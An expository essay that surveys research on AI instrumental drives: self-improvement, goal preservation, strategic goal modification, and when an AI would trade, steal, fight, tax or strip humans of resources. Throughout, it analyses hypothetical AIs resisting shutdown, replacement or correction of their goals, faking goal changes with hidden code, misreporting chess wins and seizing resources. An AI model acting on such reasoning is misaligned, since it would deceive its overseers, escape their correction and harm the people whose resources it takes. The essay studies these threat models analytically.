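If later upgrades remain as beneficial as earlier ones and take fewer resources, an agent should keep upgrading itself until it reaches some physical limit. The expected-utility model doesn't determine whether upgrades will follow this pattern.

Yudkowsky thought human evolution supported the more explosive view, because large gains in intelligence hadn't taken exponentially longer to evolve. He also pointed out that people have never been able to use the profits from science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could make the equivalent changes to itself. But evolution is indirect evidence about k, because animals didn't redesign their own brains. AI systems now do some of the work in AI research, but that doesn't settle the question either, because k depends on how much each improvement adds to the next.

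### Fear of the successor

An agent may decline upgrades even if they are powerful and take few resources. Salib (2024), a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI has the same reasons to fear a more capable AI as people do. He takes the standard argument for AI risk as given and applies it to an AI considering self-improvement. If it is hard to give a capable system the right goal, an improved version could be as dangerous to its predecessor as to humanity.

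In one of his examples, a paperclip AI builds a more powerful system to collect steel for it, and the new system takes its predecessor's hardware apart for the metal. Copying the paperclip goal into the new system may not prevent this. If the goal counts only the paperclips that the AI itself makes, the successor will count only its own, and the two will compete for the same steel. To avoid this, the AI would have to make both systems serve a single shared goal, or rewrite itself instead of building a separate machine.

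Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which AI systems acquire three abilities: improving themselves, recognising that an improved system might be dangerous, and making sure it shares their goals. A system that can improve itself might do so if it can't see the danger, and can do so safely if it can also align its successor. He thinks systems are more likely to see the danger before they can remove it, because people of ordinary intelligence can already understand the problem but nobody has solved it. He therefore predicts that AI progress will pause at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

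An AI that would prefer everyone to stop self-improving might still improve itself to avoid falling behind its competitors. Salib replies that AI systems may find it easier than people do to make and keep agreements, citing recent work in algorithmic game theory.

His argument is strong when nobody can tell what goals a new system will have, as when a developer retrains a large neural network. But it shows only that p is above zero, and the agent will still accept the upgrade if p is low enough. A paperclip agent that could double its efficiency for 10 units would accept the upgrade at any p below 44 per cent, instead of 11.

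The agent also has to consider what will happen if it doesn't improve. Suppose there is an even chance that its developers will soon replace it with a system that makes no paperclips, and that the 25 per cent upgrade would let it prevent this. Declining the upgrade then yields an expected 50 paperclips instead of 100, so the agent should accept up to a 56 per cent risk that its successor has other goals.

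Salib's argument gives agents a reason to avoid certain kinds of self-improvement, but no general reason to avoid gathering resources. Some improvements carry little risk of changing an agent's goals. The chess robot, for example, could buy a second computer and run its existing program on it. An agent that is reluctant to modify its own program might therefore spend even more effort on acquiring hardware, money and territory.

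Gans had reached a related conclusion six years earlier with a formal model in which the strong can take resources from the weak. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that increasing its power requires an AI that specialises in accumulating power. If a paperclip AI switched on such a specialist, the specialist would soon become stronger than the paperclip AI and take its resources to gain more power. The paperclip AI can predict this, so it leaves the specialist off. It will still switch on research AIs, because they have no power to take anything and it can withhold resources from them.

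Gans considered whether the paperclip AI could protect itself by giving the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it gained. He thought this might fail because, as in Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips, the specialist could never be certain that its job was finished, so it might keep accumulating power in case somebody needed it later.

Salib thought it highly debatable both that an AI would need separate specialists and that it would be unable to align them. Gans acknowledged that his result disappears if a single, integrated AI can improve itself while staying committed to its original goal, and said his paper couldn't settle whether this was possible. His model therefore best describes an AI that has to delegate to specialists it can't align, rather than one that rewrites itself, as Omohundro's does.

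### Improvements that make learning harder

An upgrade can also damage an agent without changing its goal. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study agents that use limited evidence to decide how to change the way they learn. An agent might adopt a change because it improves test results, and gradually lose the ability to learn anything that holds true outside the test.

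They illustrate this with a program that has to sort points on a line into two classes. For each point x, the program calculates a polynomial, a formula built from powers of x, and picks the class by whether the result is positive or negative. Adding another power never worsens the fit to its examples and often improves it, so the program keeps adding powers. With 20 examples and powers up to 19, it can match any set of labels perfectly, even labels chosen by coin toss, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will classify the next point correctly.

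The relevant measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can sort in every possible way. For polynomials with powers up to d, it is d + 1. An agent may have a guarantee that, with enough examples, it will probably do almost as well as the best available rule, whatever the source of the examples. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that the agent keeps this guarantee if and only if there is a finite limit on the VC dimension of all the rules it could ever reach through its own changes, taken together.

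Wang and colleagues propose that an agent should accept a change to itself only if the change passes two tests. It must improve results on separate validation data by a set margin, and the new rules must lie within a family whose size the designers capped in advance. These tests also limit how many times the agent can change itself. If its true error rate starts at 30 per cent, the lowest achievable rate is 10 per cent and every accepted change reduces the rate by at least 2 percentage points, it can make at most ten changes. But an agent that can change anything could also change the tests, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved that problem.

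*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the worry to human oversight. People correct an AI system by giving it a limited number of examples of what they want. If the system has changed itself so much that it no longer generalises from limited examples, the corrections will have little effect.

The theorem concerns a worst-case guarantee, and an agent can learn well without one. Large neural networks that can memorise random labels often still do well on new data when trained on real labels. The agents in the model are also short-sighted, since they accept any change they can prove will immediately raise their utility. A self-improver that looked further ahead would weigh the damage to its future learning, which would give it a reason to test its upgrades carefully, but not to avoid them altogether.

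### When an agent keeps its goal

Omohundro expected self-improving agents to protect their utility functions, because a chess robot that came to care about checkers would win fewer chess games. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* models this mathematically and finds that whether an agent protects its utility function depends on how it evaluates its future. Everitt, Filan and their co-authors compare three kinds of agent, all able to rewrite themselves at any time.

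They give the example of an AI that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. Because of a bug, it can also enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score.

A hedonistic agent judges each future by the utility function it will have at that time. It enters the command because it will then be perfectly satisfied whatever happens on the board. It might then care only about surviving to enjoy its score.

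An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function but assumes that it will keep choosing as it does now, even if it modifies itself. It therefore sees no difference between entering the command and not entering it, and may accidentally ruin its ability to play chess.

A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it correctly predicts that the change would make it stop trying to win. It would therefore win fewer games, so it doesn't enter the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it will also choose optimally by the original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already reached a similar result for agents that modify themselves only when they strictly gain by it. The later proof also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

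To preserve its goal, an agent therefore has to anticipate what a modification will do and judge the result by its current goal. The designers don't have to add a penalty for self-modification, which is useful because some modifications, such as faster code, are harmless. But the proof shows only that the agent will preserve its utility function. A realistic agent might still tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. It would also resist its designers if they had given it the wrong goal and wanted to change that goal.

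This result doesn't refute Salib's argument, because Everitt and his co-authors assume that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do. They call for later work to relax this assumption. Salib's AI would like to keep its goal but can't be sure that its successor will share it. A realistic agent would include p in its calculation and refuse the upgrade if the risk was too high.

### Gaining by changing the goal

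An agent can sometimes serve its present goal best by giving up part of it. Omohundro allowed for this in 2008, writing that an agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and show it to an opponent to deter an attack. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop the idea in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. They expect an agent to change its utility function if it expects the change to serve its old utility function better, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly see its utility function.

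In their leading example, a paperclip AI realises its programmers are likely to switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they know it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and what the programmers want.

Suppose an agent would make 100 paperclips if left alone but has a 60 per cent chance of being switched off before it makes any. Its expected output is 40. If a change to itself would remove the danger but halve its output, its expected output would rise to 50, so the change is worthwhile by its original goal.

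The same logic applies to bargaining. If two agents have to agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that has changed itself so that it would visibly hate to receive less than $80 will probably get at least $80. But if both have made that change, they both get nothing.

The theorem on realistic agents doesn't cover these cases. Everitt and his co-authors assume that what an agent later observes can't depend on how it has modified itself, and that assumption fails once other people can inspect the agent's goal and respond to it.

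The agent would do even better to fake the change, perhaps by hiding a program that later restored its old goal. Others would suspect this, so it would have to make its code easy to inspect, which then becomes another instrumental goal. An agent with no rivals would have no reason to do any of this, and Miller and colleagues expect it to keep its original utility function.

A series of changes can go badly wrong even if each one looks like an improvement. Miller and his co-authors imagine a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI that form an alliance and agree to value both products equally. They unexpectedly meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks would be worth the loss of every paperclip, so they agree, and the original paperclip AI ends up hating paperclips. It could have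 prevented this if, when it made the first change, it had added a rule against any later change that would be worse by its original goal. But a partner might trust it less for having such a rule.

Competition could push this process much further. Suppose that many AIs need the same scarce resources to survive, that falling slightly behind is fatal, that all have the same technology and that they can't agree to compete less. Any AI that gave a little more weight to being a trustworthy ally or a dangerous enemy would get more resources than its neighbours. The survivors would eventually devote almost all their utility functions to influencing one another, and the paperclip AI would hardly care about paperclips. They could keep more of their original goals if they agreed to limit such changes, but each would be tempted to cheat by making changes that only one neighbour could see.

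## When others own the resources

Nearly all the computers, money and power stations on Earth have owners, though matter drifting in space may not. An agent that could use these resources can trade for them, trick the owners, steal them or take them by force. The acquisition drive doesn't favour any of these methods. Each differs in what the agent could gain, what it would risk and what it would give up, so the agent can use the acquisition condition to compare them.

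### When an agent would fight

Suppose an agent holds 10 of the 100 units of resources in its world, and people own the other 90. It can trade its way to 20 units, or it can fight for all 100 and end up with nothing if it loses. If q is its chance of winning, it fights if

q × V(100) + (1 − q) × V(0) > V(20)

The table shows how high q has to be for three of the goals discussed earlier. The last two columns each change one figure. In the second-to-last column, fighting destroys 40 units, so the winner gets only 60. In the last column, people offer better terms, so trade brings the agent 40 units instead of 20.

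| Goal | V(R) | Original case | Fighting destroys 40 units | Trade brings 40 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | R | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| Diminishing, with no ceiling | √R | 45% | 58% | 63% |
| Satiable | 1 − 0.5^(R/10) | 75% | 76% | 94% |

The paperclip agent, whose goal is linear, would fight even with a one in four chance of winning, although it would probably lose everything. The parcel agent, whose goal is satiable, trades unless its chance of winning is at least about 75 per cent, because 20 units already give it that chance of delivering its parcel. Better terms of trade affect its decision a great deal, but the destruction from fighting hardly does, since 60 units would serve it almost as well as 100.

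Fighting is also more attractive to an agent if people would let it keep some resources after a defeat. If a defeated agent keeps 5 units, the paperclip agent's threshold falls from 20 to 16 per cent and the parcel agent's from 75 to 65 per cent.

Theft usually offers a smaller gain at a lower risk. Suppose the agent could secretly take enough to reach 25 units, with a 10 per cent chance that the owners catch it and confiscate everything. The paperclip agent steals, because 0.9 × 25 is 22.5. The agent with V = √R also steals, though only just (4.50 against 4.47). The parcel agent trades, because its chance of success is 75 per cent if it trades and 74 per cent if it steals. Manipulation works like theft, except that the victims hand over the resources themselves and may find out later.

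Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, made a similar comparison for an AI that has Omohundro's drives and no concern for people. Whether it attacks depends on how the expected utility of cooperating compares with that of winning and that of failing. Shulman argued that the drives are less threatening in an AI that could plausibly defeat humanity but couldn't be confident of it. Such an AI is less likely to win than the very powerful agents Omohundro had in mind, so it also has less motive to try. If nobody can build robustly safe systems, Shulman suggested, people might still reduce the danger by building ones whose demands would take few resources to satisfy, and by credibly committing to narrow the gap between what an AI gets from cooperation and what it would get from victory.

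But the stronger the AI is, the more resources people must leave it in return for cooperation. To keep the paperclip agent peaceful, they must leave it with 50 units if it has an even chance of winning and 95 if its chance is 95 per cent. At even odds, the parcel agent would settle for the 10 units it already has, but it would need 43 at 95 per cent and 65 at 99 per cent. The AI also acts on its own estimate of q, so an overconfident one may attack when it is likely to lose.

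### Why there might be a fight that both sides regret

If fighting destroys resources, there should be some division that both sides prefer to a fight. Suppose that the AI and the people each have an even chance of winning, both value resources linearly, and a fight would destroy 40 of the 100 units. Each side then expects 30 units from fighting, so both would prefer any of the many divisions that give each side more than 30.

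The two sides may fail to agree on a division if they disagree about who would win. If each believed that it had a 90 per cent chance, each would expect 54 units from a fight and refuse to accept less, and there aren't 108 units to divide. A credible demonstration of strength could prevent this. In his talk *AI and the Future of Human Morality*, Omohundro (2008) described how a gazelle that sees a cheetah may look at it and leap four feet into the air before running. The leap takes time and energy that a slow gazelle couldn't spare, so the cheetah chases a gazelle that runs immediately instead, and both animals avoid a useless chase. An AI would find it harder to demonstrate its strength this way, because showing that it could break into a power station would reveal the weakness it meant to use, and the owners could repair it.

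A shift in power is harder to deal with. Suppose people and the AI have even odds of winning a fight this year, but everyone knows that the AI will have a 90 per cent chance next year. The AI offers to share everything equally and permanently. But next year people could expect only 6 units from a fight, so the AI could demand as many as 94 and they would gain nothing by fighting. If they foresee this, they may prefer to fight now for an expected 30. That would also leave the AI worse off than equal sharing, so it would benefit from being able to bind itself to its promise.

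Omohundro thought that AI systems might be able to show they would keep a bargain by sharing their source code with one another, which people can't do. A system that wanted to keep its inner workings private could build a separate agent, like an escrow service, that both sides could inspect and that would carry out the bargain. He admitted that the details still needed working out. The inspectors would have to tell from the code what the agent would do, which is very difficult with a large neural network, and they would have to know that the AI couldn't overpower the agent later.

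### Repeated dealings and property

Owners who stay alive and productive can supply an agent again next year. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) uses this to argue that even a superintelligence with no regard for human welfare might not take everything. In his example, the AI makes paperclips and needs zinc, which people own.

He begins with a government strong enough to punish theft. The AI trades if it expects people to punish theft and the punishment would be worse for it than paying. People will punish the AI if doing so harms them less than letting the theft go. If a theft does them 5 units of harm and punishing it would do them 8, they let it go, and an AI that can predict this steals. It could take a great deal through many small thefts, unless people punished early ones anyway to discourage later ones.

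Thompson then supposes that no government can punish the AI and that people can't escape from it. If it seizes all their zinc, they have little reason to mine more. It can instead take a moderate share every year, like a tax. Let S be what it gets in the first year by seizing everything, s what it could seize in each later year, and T the yearly tax. If it values each year δ times as much as the year before, with δ between 0 and 1, it prefers the tax when

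δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

With S at 100, s at 20 and T at 50, the AI prefers the tax if δ is at least 0.625. The same condition applies if people can move their mines to the territory of a rival AI that takes less, since the first AI's later takings fall when its victims leave. Patience therefore gives the AI a reason to leave some matter with its owners, although it gave the expanding agent a reason to keep gathering matter for centuries. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

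Even an AI that will visit only once may have a reason to pay. If people have a stock of zinc, the AI takes it. If they mine only what they need for themselves, there is hardly anything to take, and an AI that wants zinc must pay in advance and wait for them to produce it. Suppose the zinc would be worth 50 units to the AI on delivery, after subtracting the payment, and the AI could get 40 units now by doing something else. It pays if it values one unit at delivery at least as much as 0.8 units now. This version of the model lets the AI trade, steal or leave, but not force people to work by threatening them. Thompson does discuss enslavement under a permanent ruler, and concludes that a patient AI would feed, treat and educate its slaves as far as this raised their output.

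All of this depends on the AI needing human work. Suppose that, after seizing the mines, it could run them with its own machines and get 80 units a year. Seizure then brings 100 units in the first year and 80 in every later one, while the tax brings only 50, so the AI seizes everything however patient it is. Thompson answers that a superintelligence has better uses for its processing power than mining zinc, so it should leave the mining to people even if it could mine better than they can. That is a reason to use the labour of people who are already there, but it doesn't show that feeding and housing them is the best use of the land and energy they need.

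An AI also has its own reasons to want property law. Omohundro told the Singularity Summit that constitutional protection for property would be very important to a system's self-preservation, presumably because any system might meet a stronger one. Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that legal rights, such as rights to own property and make contracts, would give AI systems a reason to trade with people. In the fighting example, trade was worth 20 units to the agent because it could keep what it earned. If it expected people to confiscate its earnings, peace would be worth nothing to it, and it would fight whenever it had any chance of winning.

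The strongest reason to doubt that property rights will restrain an AI is that it can save what it lawfully earns and later use it to fight. A richer agent has more to lose but may also be more likely to win. If fighting destroys nothing, the paperclip agent needs more than a 50 per cent chance of winning when it owns 50 of the 100 units, and more than 80 per cent when it owns 80. Property rights therefore restrain it only while its chance of winning stays below its share of the world's resources. The parcel agent is easier to restrain, since with 50 units it would need a 97 per cent chance of winning.

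Mark Waser, another writer on the ethics of artificial general intelligence, was more optimistic. He claimed that ethics attracts intelligent agents, so an agent clever enough to understand the benefits of cooperation would tend to behave ethically. The history of life gives this some support, since Omohundro describes how separate molecules, cells and organisms repeatedly joined into larger units because they could use resources better together. But he adds that at each step the members could still gain by cheating, and that the larger units survived only by suppressing cheats. Cooperation also benefits an agent only if its partners have something to offer or withhold. Farmers cooperate successfully with one another to raise cattle for slaughter, and an intelligent agent might treat people as farmers treat cattle.

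### An economy without consent

In 2007, the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein modeled the opposite extreme, a "jungle" economy in which stronger agents can take what weaker ones have. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* adds an AI to this economy and examines when the AI would end up with everything.

The model assumes that the stronger side always wins, that using strength consumes no resources, that one agent can rob any number of weaker ones, and that the weak can't join forces. People's strengths run from 0 to 1, and f(s) describes how much the people of strength s own. The AI starts with nothing. It takes everything if it is stronger than every person and would still gain from the economy's last unit of resources. The second condition is premise 3 applied to the whole economy. An AI that could use only 60 of 100 units would leave the other 40.

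Gans then makes the AI pay for its strength. Reaching strength y costs c(y) and lets it rob everybody weaker than y, so it chooses the y that gives it the most after costs:

(total resources of everyone weaker than y) − c(y)

The AI keeps gaining strength until it matches the strongest person if every small increase brings in more than it uses up, so that f(s) > c′(s) for every s. This must hold if the net gain from extra strength, f(s) − c′(s), never rises as s increases and is still positive when the AI matches the strongest person.

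Suppose that 100 units of resources are spread evenly over people with strengths from 0 to 1, and that an AI uses 40y² units to reach strength y. Even at y = 1, added strength brings in resources at a rate of 100 and uses them at a rate of 80, so the AI robs everyone and keeps 60 units. If reaching strength y uses 80y² units instead, the two rates are equal at y = 0.625, where the AI takes 62.5 units and keeps 31.25. Robbing everyone would leave it with only 20. It leaves people above 0.625 alone because the extra strength needed to rob them would use more resources than it brought in, so the safest owners are strong and have few possessions.

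Each step must also use no more resources than the AI has taken so far. Since it starts with nothing, the first step must require none. If that step required 10 units, the AI would be stuck, even if robbing everyone would gain it many times the resources it used. Gans notes that philosophers usually have the AI get its first resources by persuading people or selling them services, so honest trade could be the first stage of a plan to take everything.

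The assumption that the weak can't join forces matters most. Nobody in a modern society is strong enough to defend a house against everyone who might want it, and people keep their houses because courts and police forces act on behalf of large numbers of people. An AI would have to be stronger than such coalitions to take their resources, which is much harder than being stronger than any one person. The model also assumes that the winner of a conflict is certain, so it can't represent the AI in the earlier example that trades because it might lose.

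Gans argues that a paperclip AI stays weak because it can't control an AI that specializes in gaining power. He concludes that the paperclip AI can get resources only through voluntary trade, so its existence can't make people worse off. This goes too far, because people who sell it metal gain from the sale, but a hospital that needs the same metal will have to pay more. Gans also thinks his result may support proposals to stop AI systems from owning property, which is the reverse of what Salib and Goldstein recommend. They disagree partly about whether an AI without property would be too weak to fight or would have too little to lose by fighting.

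### Making seizure unprofitable

A weaker agent may be able to protect itself by making its possessions useless to a thief. Omohundro called one such method "energy encryption". Starlight is useful because, unlike waste heat, it is ordered. A weak system could scramble its stored energy in a way that only it knows how to reverse, much as people encrypt a file. If captured by a stronger system, it would throw away the key, leaving the captor with energy it couldn't use. The stronger system would therefore do better to trade.

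If people in the fighting example could protect 60 of their 90 units this way, a victorious agent would end up with 40 units instead of 100, and the paperclip agent's threshold would rise from 20 to 50 per cent.

The defence works only for resources that their owner can scramble. A captor could still take the land and machinery, and collect the starlight that arrived afterwards. It could also bargain for the key. Once the weak system has lost, it gains nothing by destroying the key, but it might keep a few units by handing the key over. A captor that expects the weak system to give in will attack anyway. To prevent this, the weak system would need a key that destroyed itself automatically, but then an accident could also destroy its energy.

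Omohundro (2009), in *Creating a Cooperative Future*, also imagined a defence he called "Mutually Assured Distraction". An agent left in peace would make itself compact and efficient, but an agent in a conflict would make its structure and movements so complicated that its rivals had to waste resources on sensing and modelling it. The rivals would do the same, leaving every agent with less for its own goals and therefore a reason to agree to coexist.

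Omohundro thought this might protect weaker agents because setting a problem can be much easier than solving it. For example, a computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. A weak agent might therefore use little computation to set problems that a much stronger one couldn't solve. He claimed only that this "appears to allow some range of weaker entities" to coexist with stronger ones, assuming that P ≠ NP, an unproved conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check.

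An attacker doesn't have to solve every problem its victim sets to distract it. It may need to understand a rival to outwit it or take over its software, but not to melt it down for metal. Distraction therefore protects information and plans much better than it protects matter and space.

### Accumulation without a goal

In these examples, agents gather resources because this serves their goals. Market competition might have the same effect even if no machine had such a goal. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which firms use machines and electricity to make consumer goods and more machines. Each machine's software contains a number, h. The machine uses the first h units of its output to make new machines and the rest to make consumer goods. It copies its software onto every machine it makes.

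Every machine needs replacing after each round of production, so the best value of h for people is 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is enough electricity for a million machines to make two units of output each. One unit replaces the machine, and the other goes to people. If a copying error changes h to 1.01 in a few machines, they make slightly more copies of themselves than the others, and their copies inherit the error.

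If buyers can read the software, the market can deal with this. Nobody pays for a machine that makes too many machines, so a firm that owns one gives it less electricity, and its line doesn't spread. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, firms give them all the same price and the same electricity, and the faulty line multiplies. In the only stable outcome, machines make nothing but machines. With the same invented production figures, three million of them would share the electricity, and each would make one unit of output, its own replacement, which would leave nothing for people.

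Ely and Szentes consider the case between these two the most realistic. Buyers can't read the software, but they see a rough measurement of how many machines a given machine has made. Let a be the largest possible error in that measurement, and G(x) the probability that the error is no more than x. A measurement above 1 + a gives a faulty machine away. Even if buyers then destroy all its offspring, its line grows in each generation by a factor of at least

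h × G(1 + a − h)

This holds as long as h is small enough for the machine to finish making its copies. Suppose errors can be as large as 0.1 in either direction, and the probability of an error falls steadily to zero as its size approaches that limit.

With h = 1.01: 1.01 × 0.995 = 1.005

With h = 1.05: 1.05 × 0.875 = 0.919

The greedier machine dies out, but the slightly greedy one spreads because buyers rarely catch it. Ely and Szentes prove that unless measurements are perfect, some slightly greedy machine can always invade the efficient economy. The only stable outcome is again one that leaves people with nothing.

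The theorem doesn't cover how long this would take. In the example, a line with h = 1.01 would need about 140 generations to double its numbers relative to normal machines. If the largest error were 0.01 instead of 0.1, and buyers still destroyed every machine they caught, the fastest-growing line would need about 14,000. Better measurement would therefore greatly slow the line's growth. Buyers in the model judge each machine by a single measurement of its parent. If they kept records over many generations, random errors would average out, and a line that made 1 per cent too many machines would eventually become detectable.

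Omohundro notes that we call a cell cancerous when it reproduces more than is good for the body, and that organisms survive by keeping such cells in check. Firms in the model can cut off any machine's electricity, but they have no reason to when a faulty machine looks like the others. They also can't alter the software. If they could wipe each new machine and install a checked copy of the software, the machine wouldn't inherit its parent's errors, so a greedy machine would have no greedy descendants.

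## A formal model of taking resources from places the agent does not value

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares concluded from a mathematical model that an agent will take resources from a place it cares nothing about whenever they are worth more to it than what it uses up to get them, however much it has elsewhere. Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, and Benson-Tilsen was a doctoral student associated with it. They built the model to examine claims like one the physicist Frank Tipler made in 2015. Space holds far more matter and energy than Earth, and Tipler argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone.

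### How the model works

The model divides the universe into n regions. Region i has a state s_i, which might describe a city, a forest or a cloud of dust. At each time step the agent splits its resources into bundles, sends one to each region and chooses an action there. The bundle determines which actions are possible, so the agent can't build a bridge in a region without sending steel. The agent can always halt, which requires no resources.

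Each region has one rule that determines its next state and another that determines the resources it returns to the agent, which may be more or less than the agent sent. At the next step, the agent has the resources it kept in reserve plus those the regions returned. Anything that makes an action possible counts as a resource, including technology such as a spaceship, which the agent may need before it can act in a distant region.

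A strategy lists all the agent's bundles and actions up to the last step. It is feasible if the agent always has the resources it sends out, if each bundle permits the chosen action, and if states and resources change as the rules require. The agent judges a strategy only by the final state of the universe:

U = U1(s1) + U2(s2) + ... + Un(sn)

The agent follows whichever feasible strategy has the highest U. It is indifferent to a region if every state of that region gives it the same utility. It then acts in that region only to affect other regions.

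Suppose there are two regions and an agent with 100 units of resources. Spending r units in the first region gives the agent √r of utility. It is indifferent to the second region, which holds 50 units that take 5 units to extract.

Leaving the second region alone: √100 = 10

Stripping it: √(100 − 5 + 50) = √145 = 12.04

The agent strips the second region. If it had to take everything or nothing, it would spare the region only if it valued leaving it alone at more than 2.04.

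That figure depends on how much the agent already has. With 10,000 units, stripping the region would gain it only 0.22, and with a million units only 0.02. Abundance elsewhere therefore makes the region much easier to protect, since a very slight preference for leaving it alone would be enough. But the gain never reaches zero, so abundance doesn't protect the region from an agent with no such preference. Tipler's argument is weak here because he would need to show that taking the Earth's resources would be a net loss for the agent, and larger supplies elsewhere don't show that.

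### The theorem and its proof

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action null if the region returns no resources beyond those the agent sent. An action preserves resources if the region returns at least everything the agent sent. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region in which every action preserves resources and at least one yields resources the agent didn't send. If the plan needs no resources to begin with, it is a "free lunch."

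In the first theorem, if the agent is indifferent to a region and could have a cheap lunch there using only resources that an optimal strategy leaves unused, then at least one optimal strategy takes something from the region. The theorem resembles free disposal, which also doesn't give the agent a reason to take anything.

The main theorem supplies the reason. Let u be the most utility the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from region i. Let Δ be the largest difference in utility between any two states of region i, which is zero if the agent is indifferent. The theorem assumes that:

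1. The agent could follow some plan in the other regions, given extra resources, that would bring it more than u + Δ there.
2. Region i offers a cheap lunch.
3. The lunch uses only resources that the plan leaves spare.
4. The lunch brings in the extra resources that the plan needs, in time for each step.

It follows that every optimal strategy includes at least one non-null action in region i.

The proof compares any strategy that has only null actions in region i with one that combines the plan and the lunch. The first strategy gets no new resources from the region, so it yields at most u elsewhere, plus at most the utility of the region's best state. The combined strategy yields more than u + Δ elsewhere, plus at least the utility of the region's worst state. Since the best state is worth only Δ more than the worst, the combined strategy has higher total utility. Therefore, no strategy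 with only null actions in region i is optimal.

In the example, u is 10 and the plan with extra resources brings 12.04, so the theorem applies if Δ is below 2.04. But the theorem's conclusion is weaker than the paper's claim that agents will "tend to seize all available resources", because a non-null action could be small. Suppose the agent can take any amount from the second region, extraction uses up one unit in every ten, and the agent loses 0.04 of utility for each unit missing at the end. Its total concern for the region is then 2, just under the threshold, and it takes only about 30 of the 50 units.

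The threshold doesn't guarantee safety either. If the agent loses 0.042 for each missing unit, its total concern for the region's 50 units is 2.1, but it still takes about 16 of them. It leaves the region alone only if each unit is worth at least 0.045 to it, or 2.25 in total.

Even an honest purchase is a non-null action, because it brings the agent a resource it didn't have. The theorem therefore doesn't separate trade from robbery. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect the agent to trade as long as trade brings in more than force would, and to switch to force when it doesn't.

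### The Bit Universe

A toy universe illustrates the theorem. Every region is a row of m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step, the agent can burn one 0 or 1 in each region, which permanently turns it into an X and yields a unit of energy. It can also use a unit of energy in a region to change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

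Suppose people live in region h, where the bits are 1010, and the agent cares only about region a, where the bits are 0000. If it uses only region a, it can burn two bits there to set the other two to 1. If it instead burns all four bits in region h, it can set all four bits in region a to 1. Burning a 0 yields as much energy as burning a 1, so the agent has no reason to spare any pattern that people have made.

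If the other regions start with at least m zeros between them, and the agent puts some weight on each of those regions, every optimal strategy burns all, or all but one, of the bits in region h. A strategy that left two unburned could be improved. If a 0 remained elsewhere, the agent could burn one of the two and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remained elsewhere, the agent must have burned at least one bit outside region h, because region h alone couldn't have supplied enough energy. It could have used the two spare bits instead and ended up with a 1 where it now has an X.

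The people lose their pattern, 1010, even if the agent gives region h some weight. If region a has a weight of 3 and region h a weight of 1, the agent still burns all of region h, for a total utility of 12. If the weights are swapped, it burns three of the bits in region a and turns region h into 1111, for a total of 13.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares infer that an agent of this kind is unlikely to satisfy human preferences, because those are complicated and independent of the agent's own. But they assume this independence in the toy universe by having the agent count 1s. If the agent instead counted the bits in region h that matched 1010, and gave that region enough weight, it would leave the region unchanged.

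### Testing the assumptions

The theorem allows the agent to place some value on the region, but only on its final state. Suppose the agent assigns a value of 3 to the second region being intact at the end, and can restore it after stripping it, using 20 units of resources. Leaving the region alone gives a utility of 10 + 3 = 13, while stripping and restoring it gives √125 + 3 = 14.18. The agent therefore strips and restores the region, and any harm to its inhabitants in the meantime doesn't affect the agent's utility. A utility function that added up the value of every step would include that harm.

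The result also depends on adding the regions' utilities together. Suppose the agent's output in the first region would fall by a fifth if it stripped the second, perhaps because its customers live there. Stripping would then yield 0.8 × 12.04 = 9.63, less than the 10 it gets otherwise, so the agent leaves the second region alone. Under the additive form, a large enough gain elsewhere always outweighs a fixed amount of concern. Here the loss grows with the agent's output, so no fixed Δ can describe it.

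Along with the additive form, the model assumes that regions affect one another only through the agent's resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that real physics has no such boundaries. A factory in one region may poison the river in the next, so the model leaves out harm that an agent does without taking resources.

In the example, extraction is worthwhile as long as it uses fewer than 50 units. Looking for resources can also be worthwhile when the agent might find nothing. If looking uses 5 units and the agent will find either 50 units or none, looking is worthwhile when the chance of success is above about 11 per cent.

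The definition of a cheap lunch is stricter than this, because it requires every action to return whatever it used. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take a lot of energy to make but return it later. A panel that takes two years to return that energy qualifies only if each time step lasts at least two years. Actions with slower returns may still be worthwhile, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

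Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite estimates, as evidence that the Earth is worth stripping for resources, that a square metre of land receives about 10^7 joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10^8 joules of chemical energy in living matter. The living matter therefore holds only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. An agent that wanted energy would gain much more by keeping the land to collect its sunlight than by burning the forests and leaving.

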